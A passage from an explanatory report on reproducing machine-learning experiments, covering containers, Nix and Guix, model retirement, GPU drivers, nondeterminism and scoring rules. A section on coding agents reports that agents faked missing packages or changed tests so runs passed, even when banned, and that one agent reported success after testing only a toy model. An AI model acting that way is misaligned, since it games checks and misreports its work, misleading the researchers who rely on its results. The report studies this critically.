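A virtual machine stores even more, because its disk file includes the kernel as well as the programs. If the author had saved the digit project this way, the reader could start it with an emulator such as QEMU:

```
qemu-system-x86_64 -m 8G -drive file=digits.qcow2,format=qcow2
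```

The command gives the simulated computer eight gigabytes of memory and the saved disk. Virtual machines are necessary for experiments that alter the kernel. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that set up published research software, includes five tasks that require a custom Linux kernel, which a container cannot run. For an ordinary PyTorch project, a virtual machine adds little except size and makes the GPU harder to access.

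### Containers on computing clusters

Researchers often train models on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. Clusters often don't allow Docker because its usual set-up relies on a background service with administrator rights, and anyone who can give that service commands can read or change other people's files.

Many clusters offer Apptainer instead. It runs a container with the ordinary permissions of the person who started it, and it works with the scheduling software that shares out a cluster's computers. Apptainer began in 2015 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory under the name Singularity, which many older instructions still use. It can convert a Docker image into a single file of its own format:

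```
apptainer build digits.sif docker-archive:digits.tar
apptainer run --nv digits.sif
```

Apptainer's `--nv` option lets the container use the cluster's own Nvidia driver. Apptainer isolates programs less strictly than Docker. By default it gives the container access to the user's home folder, and Python may load packages from there instead of those in the image. The container's own files are also read-only by default, so a script that saves its checkpoint to `/app` will fail on the cluster even though it worked in Docker.

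### Nix and Guix

Nix and Guix are functional package managers. They treat a build as a mathematical function, so the same source code, compiler, libraries and build script should produce the same result. Their recipes name all these inputs and include a hash of the source code. Nix runs the build in a sandbox, where it cannot use software that the recipe leaves out.

Nix also identifies each build by a hash of all its inputs, as *Lila* (2026) explains. If the compiler changes, Nix treats the result as a different package and stores it in a different folder, so several versions of NumPy can exist on the same computer. Nix can then check an online store, called a binary cache, for a finished copy before building anything.

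With Guix, the reader could run the digit project with one command:

```
guix time-machine --commit=4f2a... -- shell python \
  python-pytorch python-torchvision python-numpy -- python3 train.py
```

Guix's developers keep their recipes in Git, which records every change to a set of files. The commit, shortened here, identifies the whole collection of recipes at one moment, so it pins Python, PyTorch, Pillow, the compiler and everything they depend on. An author who picks a commit has to accept whatever version of PyTorch the collection had then. Guix's main collection also contains only free software, so a version of PyTorch that uses Nvidia's libraries has to come from somewhere else.

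The best evidence for this approach comes from an earlier study by the team that rebuilt the Docker images. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) ran 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots of Nix's package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. In every snapshot, more than 99% of the packages built successfully. Between 69% and 91% were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, apart from a dip in June 2020, when a change to pip altered most Python packages.

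The comparison with the 72% for Dockerfiles is not entirely fair. Nix's official cache supplied each package's source code and build tools, so no build could fail because a website had vanished or another package had failed. The Docker builds had to fetch everything again from its original source. Nix's maintainers had also built the original packages automatically on their own servers, while the Dockerfiles came from thousands of unrelated projects. The Nix study shows that recipes with fixed inputs keep working as long as somebody preserves the inputs.

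*Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examined F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Looking back five years, it could still test only half of the apps that had once been reproducible, mainly because the others had become harder to rebuild. It recommends that developers put the source code of an app and all its dependencies in a long-term archive such as Software Heritage. Guix's developers are already working with that archive.

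Functional package managers also take effort to learn, and some software doesn't fit them. *Reproducible container solutions for codes and workflows in materials science* (2025) describes a project that used Guix to build small containers for Apptainer. The project could not use Guix for a few programs, and their containers were larger and less reproducible. *Nix* (2026), a review of the system's remaining problems, adds that Nix users still have no complete way to decide whose finished builds to trust.

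### Coding agents that rebuild environments

When authors publish only source code, a coding agent can try to work out which software is missing, using the error messages from each attempt to decide what to change.

Reported success rates depend heavily on what counts as a working environment. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that its agent built about 80% of projects across nine programming languages. *SetupX* (2026) describes an agent for Python projects. According to Matter, its developers found that 90% of projects passed a check that only scanned the code for missing packages, but 38% passed a check that loaded the packages in the container.

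DeployBench is a more demanding test. Wang and colleagues gave agents 51 tasks based on published research software, 25 of them from AI. Each agent got the paper, the code and a bare Linux cloud machine, and had 10 to 60 minutes. The agents were not allowed to use Docker. A hidden program then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments, such as a few training steps, and checked the output. The researchers had first got every task working themselves, so all were possible.

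GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of five models, completed 51.0% of the tasks, and the weakest completed 7.8%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the best rate is probably higher now. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 40% of the ten older tasks and 54% of the newer ones, but ten tasks are too few to measure the effect of age. One older project, a data storage system from 2011, relied on parts of a library that the library's developers had since removed. GPT-5.3-Codex got the project running by writing a 52-line replacement for the missing part and changing eight other files.

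In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own. In one of these, GPT-5.3-Codex set up the software for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models by training relatively few parameters. The agent tested the method only on a toy model and reported success. The paper's own experiment then crashed because the agent had not installed a package that loads the real language model.

*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of building an environment between several agents that plan, write a Dockerfile, run it and interpret the errors. Across four model settings, it produced working environments for an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects, compared with 23.5 for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code with the same models. However, it used 2 to 10 times as much text. The team warns that an image that builds and starts may still be wrong, for example when the tests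 silently skip a part whose package is missing.

*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses mistakes that show up late. For example, an agent installs the wrong version of Node, a system for running JavaScript, and nothing fails until a much later step. The paper's agent divides the work into blocks and saves the container after each one, so it can return to the block that caused the trouble. It succeeded on 70.4% of 54 projects from one benchmark, compared with 46.3% for an earlier agent. When it has finished, it repeats all its steps in a clean container, because a set-up may depend on a temporary change that nobody recorded, which would leave other people unable to use it.

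Reusable repair rules can fix old builds with fewer build attempts than agents. Nourry and Higo had a language model write such rules, including one that reads the name of a missing compiler from the error message and installs it. That rule alone repaired 22 cases in seven projects. On a common set of 50 failures, the rules and individual agents restored similar numbers of builds, but the agents needed 2.3 to 3.6 times as many build attempts for each success. The rules and agents restored different cases, and together they fixed between 37 and 39 of the 50.

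Agents also sometimes fake the missing software. Matter built small projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a private company server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute or changed the tests. The agent in SetupX, using Qwen3.5 Plus, did so in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit ban in its instructions. Both systems Matter examined usually recorded such runs as successful.

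In a reproduction, this could be worse than a crash. If an agent replaced the scoring program that Arvan and colleagues could not install with its own, the resulting score would look like a reproduction but use a different measure. Matter got better results with a simpler agent that had a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. With this setup, neither of the two models he tested cheated in any of 16 runs.

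## Data, hosted models and hardware that a container leaves out

A container image can preserve an experiment's software for years, but it cannot hold everything that some experiments need. The data may be confidential, a company may run the model on its own servers, or the training may need more GPUs than a second team has. The image also depends on the host computer's graphics driver and processor.

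*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often some of these obstacles rule out a reproduction before it starts. To choose published experiments for testing AI agents, the team began with 742 Spotlight papers, a distinction for highly rated work, from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Only 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of the 241 at random and had to drop 14.

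| What happened to the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dropped because code or other artifacts were missing | 6 |
| Dropped because it needed too much computing | 4 |
| Dropped because it relied on a closed model, whose weights the owner keeps private | 4 |
| Kept | 36 |

The team had to exclude 28% of the sampled papers, even though all of them appeared to have code. The separate counts are rough, since four papers out of 50 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The count of missing artifacts does not distinguish withheld data from missing code. The team includes researchers from Google and had servers with eight H100s, a powerful data-centre GPU, so a typical university group would probably have dropped more papers for lack of computing power. Limits on computing or access also prevented the team from checking 65 of the 1,463 scores reported in the 36 papers they kept.

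### Data that authors cannot share

The digit images in MNIST take up about 11 megabytes and anyone may download them, so a researcher who trains a digit classifier on them can copy them into the container image. Patient records are often too private to include, as Arvan and colleagues acknowledged when they called for self-contained artifacts.

Some medical data is available under supervision. MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, is open to researchers who complete a course on research ethics and sign an agreement not to pass the records on. An author who trained a model on MIMIC can publish an image without the records, and a reader with approval can attach a copy when starting the container:

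```
docker run -v /secure/mimic:/data:ro icu:paper
```

The `-v` option makes a folder on the reader's computer appear inside the container, and `ro` stops the program from changing it. Approved readers can execute this package, but it is not self-contained. MIMIC's maintainers issue new versions, so the author should also state which release the experiment used and publish a hash of each file. Including a few invented patient records in the image would let everyone else check that the code runs, but not whether the published score is right.

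Commercial licences can also keep data out of a container. The Linguistic Data Consortium charges non-members for the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their grammar. A team that buys a copy is not allowed to include it in a public package, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to buy one too.

Withdrawn datasets are harder to handle because no reader can get them legitimately. In 2020, MIT researchers withdrew the widely used 80 Million Tiny Images dataset and asked people to delete their copies after other researchers found racist and misogynistic labels in it. A self-contained artifact that includes such a dataset keeps the experiment repeatable by continuing to distribute material that the dataset's creators wanted to remove.

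LAION-5B, released in 2022 for training image models, contained nearly six billion image links with captions but not the images themselves. Teams had to download the images from the original websites, and later teams found that some were no longer available. LAION, the organisation behind it, took the list offline in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found that it included links to child sexual abuse material, and published a cleaned version in 2024. A team repeating a 2022 experiment has to use the cleaned list and will train on somewhat different images.

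Other datasets are too big to package easily. The standard ImageNet training set, commonly used to benchmark image classifiers, takes up 138 gigabytes. Arvan and colleagues suggest that conferences let authors with slow internet connections submit packages later or in another form, but readers with slow connections would still have to download the files.

### Models that a company hosts

Suppose the digit project's author also wants to test how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can read images, recognises the digits. The author's script sends each image to OpenAI's servers with a request to name the digit, and the servers return an answer. GPT-4o is a hosted model, meaning that OpenAI runs it, keeps its weights private and lets other people's programs use it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The container can therefore hold the script, the wording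 of the request and the name `gpt-4o`, but not the model.

Any part of an experiment that calls GPT-4o through OpenAI's API will stop working when OpenAI shuts the model down, which it plans to do on 14 January 2027. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its schedule shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice.

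Some experiments become impossible to repeat even earlier. If the author had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on examples of digits), a new team could not repeat that step today. Since May 2026, OpenAI has not let organisations start fine-tuning if they had never done it before. It also scheduled the removal of a feature that stored prompts (the instructions sent to a model) on its servers for 30 November 2026. Authors who relied on it need to have their prompts in their code by then.

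Hosted models are now common in published research. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, had a language model list every model used in 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to June 2026. They checked 100 of the papers by hand and found the lists about 95% accurate. Nearly half of the papers published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They then looked up what had happened to those models.

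| Papers that used a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one model deprecated (its retirement announced or complete) | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one model shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such model shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6% is not the share of papers that nobody can reproduce, because a deprecated model keeps working until its shutdown date, and a paper may have used a retired model only for a side comparison or to label some data. For the 1,348 papers at the bottom of the table, nobody can repeat any of the experiments on those companies' models through official channels. That number will grow quickly, because the number of papers that cite deprecated models nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

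Authors also tend not to record the exact version of the model they used. OpenAI can change which version a name such as `gpt-4o` refers to, whereas `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` identifies one snapshot. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models that Dong and colleagues collected gave an exact snapshot.

Model retirement also affects medical research. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) extracted model names from the abstracts of papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model was due to be retired within two years of the paper's publication or, in 256 cases, had already been retired. A third of the 172 papers that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after the company had withdrawn it.

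The 41.6% figure is already too low. Wolfrath and colleagues counted none of the roughly 1,300 GPT-4o papers because the model had no retirement date when they compiled their dates. OpenAI has since set one, which puts every GPT-4o paper published since mid-January 2025 within the two-year window. The team also used a GPT-4o snapshot, through Microsoft's cloud service, to extract the model names.

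Models with public weights can disappear from hosted services too. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight such models identified the structure of a prompt when asked repeatedly. He reached all of them through one commercial service, which withdrew four within ten weeks. In principle another team could download the weights and run the models itself, but the largest has 675 billion weights, which take up more than a terabyte at the usual two bytes each. Sarkar also tried a large DeepSeek model and got no usable answers. He suspects that his program's time limit was too short, but he cannot check because the service has retired that model too.

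### What happened when a team re-ran such studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published experiments with OpenAI's models. Of the 85 papers they examined from two 2024 software engineering conferences, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could run only five of the 18. It put these five experiments in containers, repeated each one 15 to 30 times, and checked whether the published scores fell within the range of 95% of its own results.

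Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce five studies. Two reproduced in part and three did not reproduce. One of those three tested how well language models translate programs between programming languages. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but the re-runs gave between 46% and 55%. The paper had not specified the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one.

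Another failure concerned a method for improving language models' summaries of computer code. Most of the original experiments used a model that OpenAI had since retired, so the team could not attempt them. It repeated the rest with a version of GPT-3.5 that was still available. The method had improved summaries of Python and PHP code in the paper, but it made them worse in the re-runs. The change of model may have reversed the finding, although the missing instructions for running the method could also explain the difference.

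Missing files and unspecified dependency versions each affected six of the 18 papers, and retired models affected five. A good container would have solved the dependency problems. Dong and colleagues overstate this study when they cite it as showing that none of 85 papers could be fully reproduced, because the study's team ran only five.

### Preserving results from hosted models

Dong and colleagues propose that authors report each hosted model's exact version, the service they used to access it, its retirement date if it has one, and the cost. Authors would also have to say what a reader can do once the model is no longer available. They could publish the model's raw answers, repeat the experiment with a named model whose weights are public, or state that exact reproduction will be impossible.

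In the digit project, publishing GPT-4o's answer for every image would let a reader recalculate its error rate and find mistakes in the scoring script. In Sarkar's study, 293 saved raw outputs let him combine his repeated measurements by a different but equally reasonable rule without querying the models again, and four of the eight rows in his ranking changed. But saved answers can't show how GPT-4o would have responded to a reworded request or to new images.

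A model with public weights can go into the package. The most popular size in language-processing papers, seven to eight billion parameters, takes up about 16 gigabytes. Using a packaged model instead of a hosted one removes the dependence on a company but changes the experiment, since a claim about GPT-4o cannot be tested on another model.

Companies could solve the problem by keeping old models available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to store the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but not to keep the models publicly available. Anthropic says that the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number, and lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring them. Storing the weights would allow Anthropic to bring a model back later.

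### How a container uses the host's graphics driver

The command `docker run digits:paper` trains the digit classifier on the computer's main processor, because Docker does not give containers access to a GPU by default. On a computer with an Nvidia GPU, the reader can add two options:

```
docker run --runtime=nvidia --gpus all digits:paper
```

Programs control a GPU through its driver, which a container gets from the host computer. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* explains that the driver package consists of components that run inside the operating system's kernel and a library, `libcuda.so`, that ordinary programs load. Containers share the host's kernel, so an image cannot bring its own kernel components, and the host supplies the library too because it has to match them. The image supplies the rest of the software that PyTorch needs from CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general programs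 on GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the host needs the driver but not the CUDA toolkit, which developers use to build such programs.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how the two halves come together:

1. Docker passes a description of the container to the NVIDIA Container Runtime, a small program on the host.
2. The runtime adds a hook to the description. A hook is a program that runs automatically at a set moment. The runtime then passes the description to runC, the tool that creates the container.
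3. runC creates the container but runs the hook before starting the training script.
4. The hook reads which GPUs the reader asked for and calls another tool, which makes those GPUs and the host's driver files available inside the container.
5. The training script starts. PyTorch, from the image, loads `libcuda.so`, from the host, and uses it to send work to the GPU.

If the host has no working driver, step 4 has nothing to bring in. Sarus' *NVIDIA Container Runtime hook* lists the same driver requirement for Sarus, a container system for supercomputers that uses Nvidia's hook.

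Lock files and image digests do not fix the version of the Nvidia driver, because the driver belongs to the host. A newer driver rarely breaks an old image, since Nvidia guarantees that newer drivers work with programs built for older versions of CUDA. But if a cluster's administrators have not updated the driver for years, a recent image may work only if it avoids certain features or if they install an extra compatibility package.

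### Why an old image can fail on a new GPU

An up-to-date driver is not always enough. GPU programs consist of small routines called kernels, which are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Developers compile these routines into machine code for particular generations of GPU, which Nvidia identifies with labels such as `sm_90`. A PyTorch release typically contains routines for the generations its developers chose to support at the time.

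The digit project uses PyTorch 2.1.0, released in October 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025, belongs to a later GPU generation, Blackwell, labeled `sm_120`. In the forum thread *Is there a PyTorch build that supports NVIDIA RTX 5090*, a user who tried an older PyTorch build on this card got a warning that the build supported only generations from `sm_61` to `sm_90`. The program then crashed with the message "no kernel image is available for execution on the device". Here "kernel image" means a compiled GPU routine, not a container image.

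A reply in another thread, *Support for NVIDIA RTX 5090 (CUDA SM_120)*, explains that the PyTorch builds for CUDA 12.1, from releases 2.1 to 2.5, are too old for Blackwell, which needs CUDA 12.8 or later. The digit image contains one of these builds, so it would load and find the card, then crash when training started. Official container images have had the same problem. In *CUDA error*, a thread on the forum of vLLM, a program for running language models, a reply attributes an identical crash to missing routines for the new card in images up to version 0.8.5.

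The reader can run the digit image on an older GPU or on the main processor, which is fast enough for such a small network. Larger experiments need a GPU, so a reader who has only the new card must rebuild the image with a newer PyTorch. This replaces the version the author pinned and may change the score. Sometimes the reader also has to compile other libraries for the new GPU. In an example from Wang, Meng and colleagues, an AI agent could not install a working set of image-analysis libraries for H100 GPUs, and a later agent succeeded with instructions for building them from source.

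A container also uses the host's CPU. A program compiled to use extra instructions for fast arithmetic crashes on a CPU that lacks them. Mathematical libraries often avoid this by choosing a routine that suits the CPU, but different routines may round differently. The GPU model, driver version and CPU model are therefore worth publishing alongside the image.

### Experiments that cost too much to repeat

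Some experiments are too expensive for almost anyone to repeat. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. A laboratory with eight of these GPUs would need about 440 years. Meta published the weights, so other teams can check how well the finished model performs without repeating the training.

Much smaller experiments can also exceed a replicator's budget. One of the eight papers that Arvan and colleagues tested came with code that its authors said would not run on a single GPU. The team happened to have a computer with several. Their budget covered only one of the 200 training passes in the paper on labels and written explanations. That pass took just under an hour on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, so all 200 could have taken about eight days.

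With hosted models, replicators pay for each request. Angermeir and colleagues limited spending to $500 per study. Each repetition of the program-translation experiment cost about $30, even though they included only two of its five source languages, so they stopped after 15 repetitions instead of the planned 30. For each of the other four studies, all 30 repetitions together cost about $30 to $40.

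The usual answer is to run a smaller version of the experiment. What this can show depends on what the replicator leaves out.

| Shortcut | What it can check | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Train for a few passes | The training code starts and the model learns | The final score, and any failure late in training |
| Use a small part of the data | The steps from data to score work together | Differences between methods that only more data would reveal |
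| Score the authors' checkpoint | The saved model gets the published score | Whether the training code produces that model |
| Repeat some of the comparisons | The chosen scores | The rest of the table, and perhaps the overall ranking |

Arvan and colleagues got results for two papers, and these shortcuts reproduced the published scores much more closely for one than for the other. The researchers measured the spread between the published and new scores as a percentage of the average score. For the paper on labels and written explanations, the spread was 3% even after a single training pass. For ReasonBERT, whose quick experiments used samples of only 16 examples, it ranged from 17% to 140% across five models, so the results were too noisy to confirm which model was best.

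A short test can also miss bugs. The code for multilingual sentence representations crashed after about an hour, so a five-minute test would have passed. A test on one GPU would miss a bug that appears only when the program splits its data across several GPUs.

Scoring a checkpoint is the most common way to avoid repeating the training. Of the 1,029 scores that Wang, Meng and colleagues used to test agents, 398 required only evaluation. They note that such a run does not count as repeating the training. If the digit project's author had accidentally trained on the test images, the checkpoint would reproduce its excellent score every time. Training again from the published data might expose the mistake, because a correct run would give a worse score.

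### Where to keep the package

Even a complete package is useless if its host website closes. Arvan and colleagues put their packages on Zenodo, a free archive run by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Zenodo gives each upload a permanent identifier and does not let authors replace the files, so a correction becomes a new version with its own identifier. It promises to keep files for as long as the archive exists, and CERN has research planned for at least the next two decades. The standard limit is 50 gigabytes per upload, enough for most container images but not for the largest models or datasets.

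ResearchCompendia.org has closed. The statistician Victoria Stodden and colleagues set it up in the 2010s to publish the code and data behind scientific papers so that other people could check the results. Whole Tale, which let readers run experiments online, has closed too. Such services are expensive to keep going because somebody has to maintain the software and, if readers can run code there, pay for the computers. An archive only has to store files. Authors can use an online service for convenience and keep a complete copy in an archive in case the service closes.

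Commercial code-hosting sites are not archives. Google closed Google Code in 2016, and in 2020 Bitbucket deleted all projects that used Mercurial, an alternative to Git. Authors can also delete their own projects. Angermeir and colleagues found that one paper with an official badge for available artifacts no longer had any because its repository had expired within about a year.

The containers that Angermeir and colleagues built also depend on other people's hosts. Some authors publish code without a licence, so nobody else has clear permission to redistribute it. To avoid infringing copyright, Angermeir and colleagues left the original files out of their package, which downloads them when a reader runs it. If the original authors remove their files, the package will stop working too.

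## When a re-run counts as a success

Suppose a reader runs the training script from the digit project's complete package to the end. The paper reports an accuracy of 98.7%, and the reader gets 98.4%. Whether this counts as a successful reproduction depends on how much the score varies from run to run and on the rule for comparing the two numbers. Researchers use several rules, and the same re-run can succeed under one and fail under another.

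### Why identical code gives different numbers

The digit script reads its images in random order, and that order affects the result. The network adjusts its weights after each batch, a small group of images, and each adjustment starts from the weights the previous adjustment produced. Two runs that read the same images in different orders therefore finish with different weights.

Setting a seed fixes the shuffle order only if the program makes the same random draws in the same sequence. If the author adds a step that draws one extra number, every later draw from that generator changes, even though the seed is still 7. Python, NumPy and PyTorch also have separate generators, so a script that seeds only PyTorch but shuffles with NumPy will shuffle differently on each run.

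Rounding causes differences between runs even when every seed is fixed. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,238 and rounds that to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that adding up eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, although the exact answer is zero.

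A GPU divides a long sum among its cores. In some routines, each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can vary between runs, and the same program can give different results on the same machine. Most neural network routines avoid this by combining the partial sums in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The lab notes that a language model normally generates text without using any routine whose order of addition varies. Such routines do appear in one common training step, the backward pass of attention, which works out how to correct the part of the model that relates words to each other.

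Two readers with the same container image and the same seed can still get different scores if one has an older GPU. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, contains many routines for the same multiplication and picks one based on the GPU model and the size of the matrices. These routines split the sum in different ways. The GPU's matrix circuits also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that Nvidia has not officially documented.

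A language model that serves many users can also give different outputs for the same prompt because the server processes several requests together in a batch to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at that moment, and that the GPU routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes. This slightly changes the rounding errors, and the differences grow from layer to layer and from word to word until the model chooses a different word. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, the choice of sub-network can also depend on the other requests in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025).

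Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a version of Qwen3, a language model with public weights, with the temperature set to zero. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so all the answers should have been the same, but the lab got 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

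A wording change like this would rarely affect a benchmark score, but other changes do. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all change a model's answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. A tiny rounding difference in an early step can change the rest of the reasoning and the model's accuracy. A reader who reduces the batch size to fit a model on a smaller GPU may therefore get a different score even though the method is the same.

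### What deterministic settings fix and what they cost

The author of the digit project can remove most of the variation on one machine with five lines:

```
random.seed(7)
numpy.random.seed(7)
torch.manual_seed(7)
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False
```

The first three lines seed the three generators. The fourth makes PyTorch use routines that give the same result every time, or stop with an error if an operation has no such routine. The last line prevents PyTorch from timing several routines at the start and keeping the fastest, which may be a different one on the next run.

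Routines that add numbers in a fixed order often take longer. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a widely used version of attention's backward pass, which recalculates some values to avoid adding numbers in whatever order they arrive. This requires 40% more arithmetic.

The five lines do not help on a busy server, because the batch size keeps changing. The lab therefore rewrote the routines to split each sum the same way however many requests arrive together, a property called batch invariance. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The lab then timed 1,000 requests to a smaller Qwen model on one GPU.

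| Set-up | Time for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 26 seconds |
| First deterministic version | 55 seconds |
| Deterministic version with a faster attention routine | 42 seconds |

The best deterministic version took about 60% longer than the ordinary server. The lab had made little effort to speed up its code, so the slowdown may shrink. These timings cover only text generation, and a training run may slow down by a different amount.

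LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving language models, that builds on the lab's work. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) uses batch invariance to test GPU routines that language models write, accepting a faster routine only if it passes. A less demanding remedy is to do sensitive steps, such as calculating attention scores, with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which reduces rounding errors but does not eliminate them.

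*DiFR* points out that batch-invariant routines guarantee identical results only if the model, the software and the GPU all stay the same. A container image cannot control which GPU a re-run uses.

Deterministic settings also don't correct for a lucky seed. If the digit project's author tried 20 seeds and published the best result, the package will reproduce that result exactly on the same GPU, and a reader who never changes the seed will not notice that the other 19 scores were lower.

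Exact repetition still helps with finding mistakes, because any difference between two runs must then come from a change someone made. It can also affect whether training works. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from the rewards they earn. Separate programs generated the answers and did the training, and they rounded numbers differently. Without a correction for the mismatch, the rewards collapsed partway through. When the lab made the programs agree to the last bit, training went smoothly with no correction.

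### Identical results and matching conclusions

Under the strictest rule, a re-run succeeds only if it gives exactly the published result. This is reasonable if the reader only runs a scoring script on the authors' saved outputs, since the script does simple arithmetic on fixed files. Arvan did this for the text simplification system and got exactly the published figures. But if the reader retrains a network on a different GPU, most honest attempts would fail under this rule.

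Gundersen and colleagues used a looser rule that allows the numbers to differ. They defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, and put each re-run experiment into one of three classes:

- It was identical if it gave the original outcome.
- It was consistent if the outcome differed but the same analysis led to the same conclusion.
- It failed if neither was true.

They then combined these results for each paper. They counted a paper as a success if every experiment they completed gave identical or consistent results, a partial success if some failed, and a failure if all did. If they completed none, they recorded no result.

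The rule tests what readers usually take from a paper, such as "the new method beats the old one", but it doesn't account for the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a paper reports 90% for its own method and 80% for an older one. A re-run that gives 70% and 65% is consistent, although both scores are far too low. If the paper instead reports 80.1% and 80.0%, a re-run that gives 79.9% and 80.0% fails because of a difference that a new seed could easily cause.

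The way Gundersen and colleagues combined results also made it easier for a paper to count as a success if they completed few of its experiments. One paper counted as a success after they had completed one of its ten experiments, although nobody knows whether the other nine would have matched the paper's results.

### The coefficient of variation

Belz, whose definition of reproducibility comes from the science of measurement, prefers to report how close the scores are instead of sorting them into successes and failures. Her measure for single scores is CV*, a version of the coefficient of variation corrected for small samples:

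```
CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|
```

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean and s* is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The star marks a correction, because the usual formula tends to underestimate the spread when there are few scores. A CV* of 0 means all the scores are the same.

For example, Arvan and colleagues re-ran the paper on labels and written explanations and got an accuracy of 87.72%, compared with the published 90.52%.

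1. The mean is (90.52 + 87.72) / 2 = 89.12.
2. The gap is 2.80, so the ordinary standard deviation is 2.80 / √2 = 1.98.
3. The correction for two scores is to divide by 0.798, which gives s* = 2.48.
4. Dividing 2.48 by 89.12 gives 0.0278. Multiplying by 1 + 1/8, and then by 100, gives CV* = 3.13.

With two scores, the two corrections together raise the result by about 41%, which nearly cancels the division by √2 in step 2. CV* is then very nearly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their mean, and it cannot reach 200 if both scores are positive.

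CV* has no pass mark, so someone still has to decide whether 3.13 is good. Its value also depends on whether the results are reported as accuracies or error rates. As error rates, the two scores would be 9.48% and 12.28%, still 2.80 points apart, but CV* would be 25.7. Comparing CV* between papers therefore makes sense only if they use the same kind of score.

Belz's later framework, QRA++, uses a different measure for each kind of result. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) lists four kinds. CV* compares single scores, correlations compare sets of scores, and agreement statistics compare labels that people or programs attach to text. For findings, the measure is the share that the re-run confirms, and the paper counts each ranking of one system above another as a finding.

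The re-run of ReasonBERT shows why a set of scores needs more than CV*. Arvan and colleagues compared five models on the same test.

| Model | Published score | Re-run score | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonBERT, version R | 41.3 | 34.79 | 17.04 |
| ReasonBERT, version B | 33.2 | 5.81 | 139.92 |
| SpanBERT | 15.7 | 10.07 | 43.53 |
| SSPT | 10.8 | 4.92 | 74.51 |
| BERT | 9.9 | 5.78 | 52.25 |

Every CV* is large, and every re-run score is lower than the published one. The re-run looks fairly good by two other measures. Its scores have a correlation of 0.74 with the published scores, and it confirms eight of the ten rankings between pairs of models. But one of the two rankings it reverses placed ReasonBERT's version B above SpanBERT, and that ranking matters more to the paper than the order of the two weakest models.

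*RecourseBench* (2026) uses both approaches to benchmark algorithmic recourse methods, which identify changes a person could make to get a different decision from a model, for example on a loan. It checks whether each method's claims hold up and reports CV* for the individual scores.

### A prediction interval from five runs

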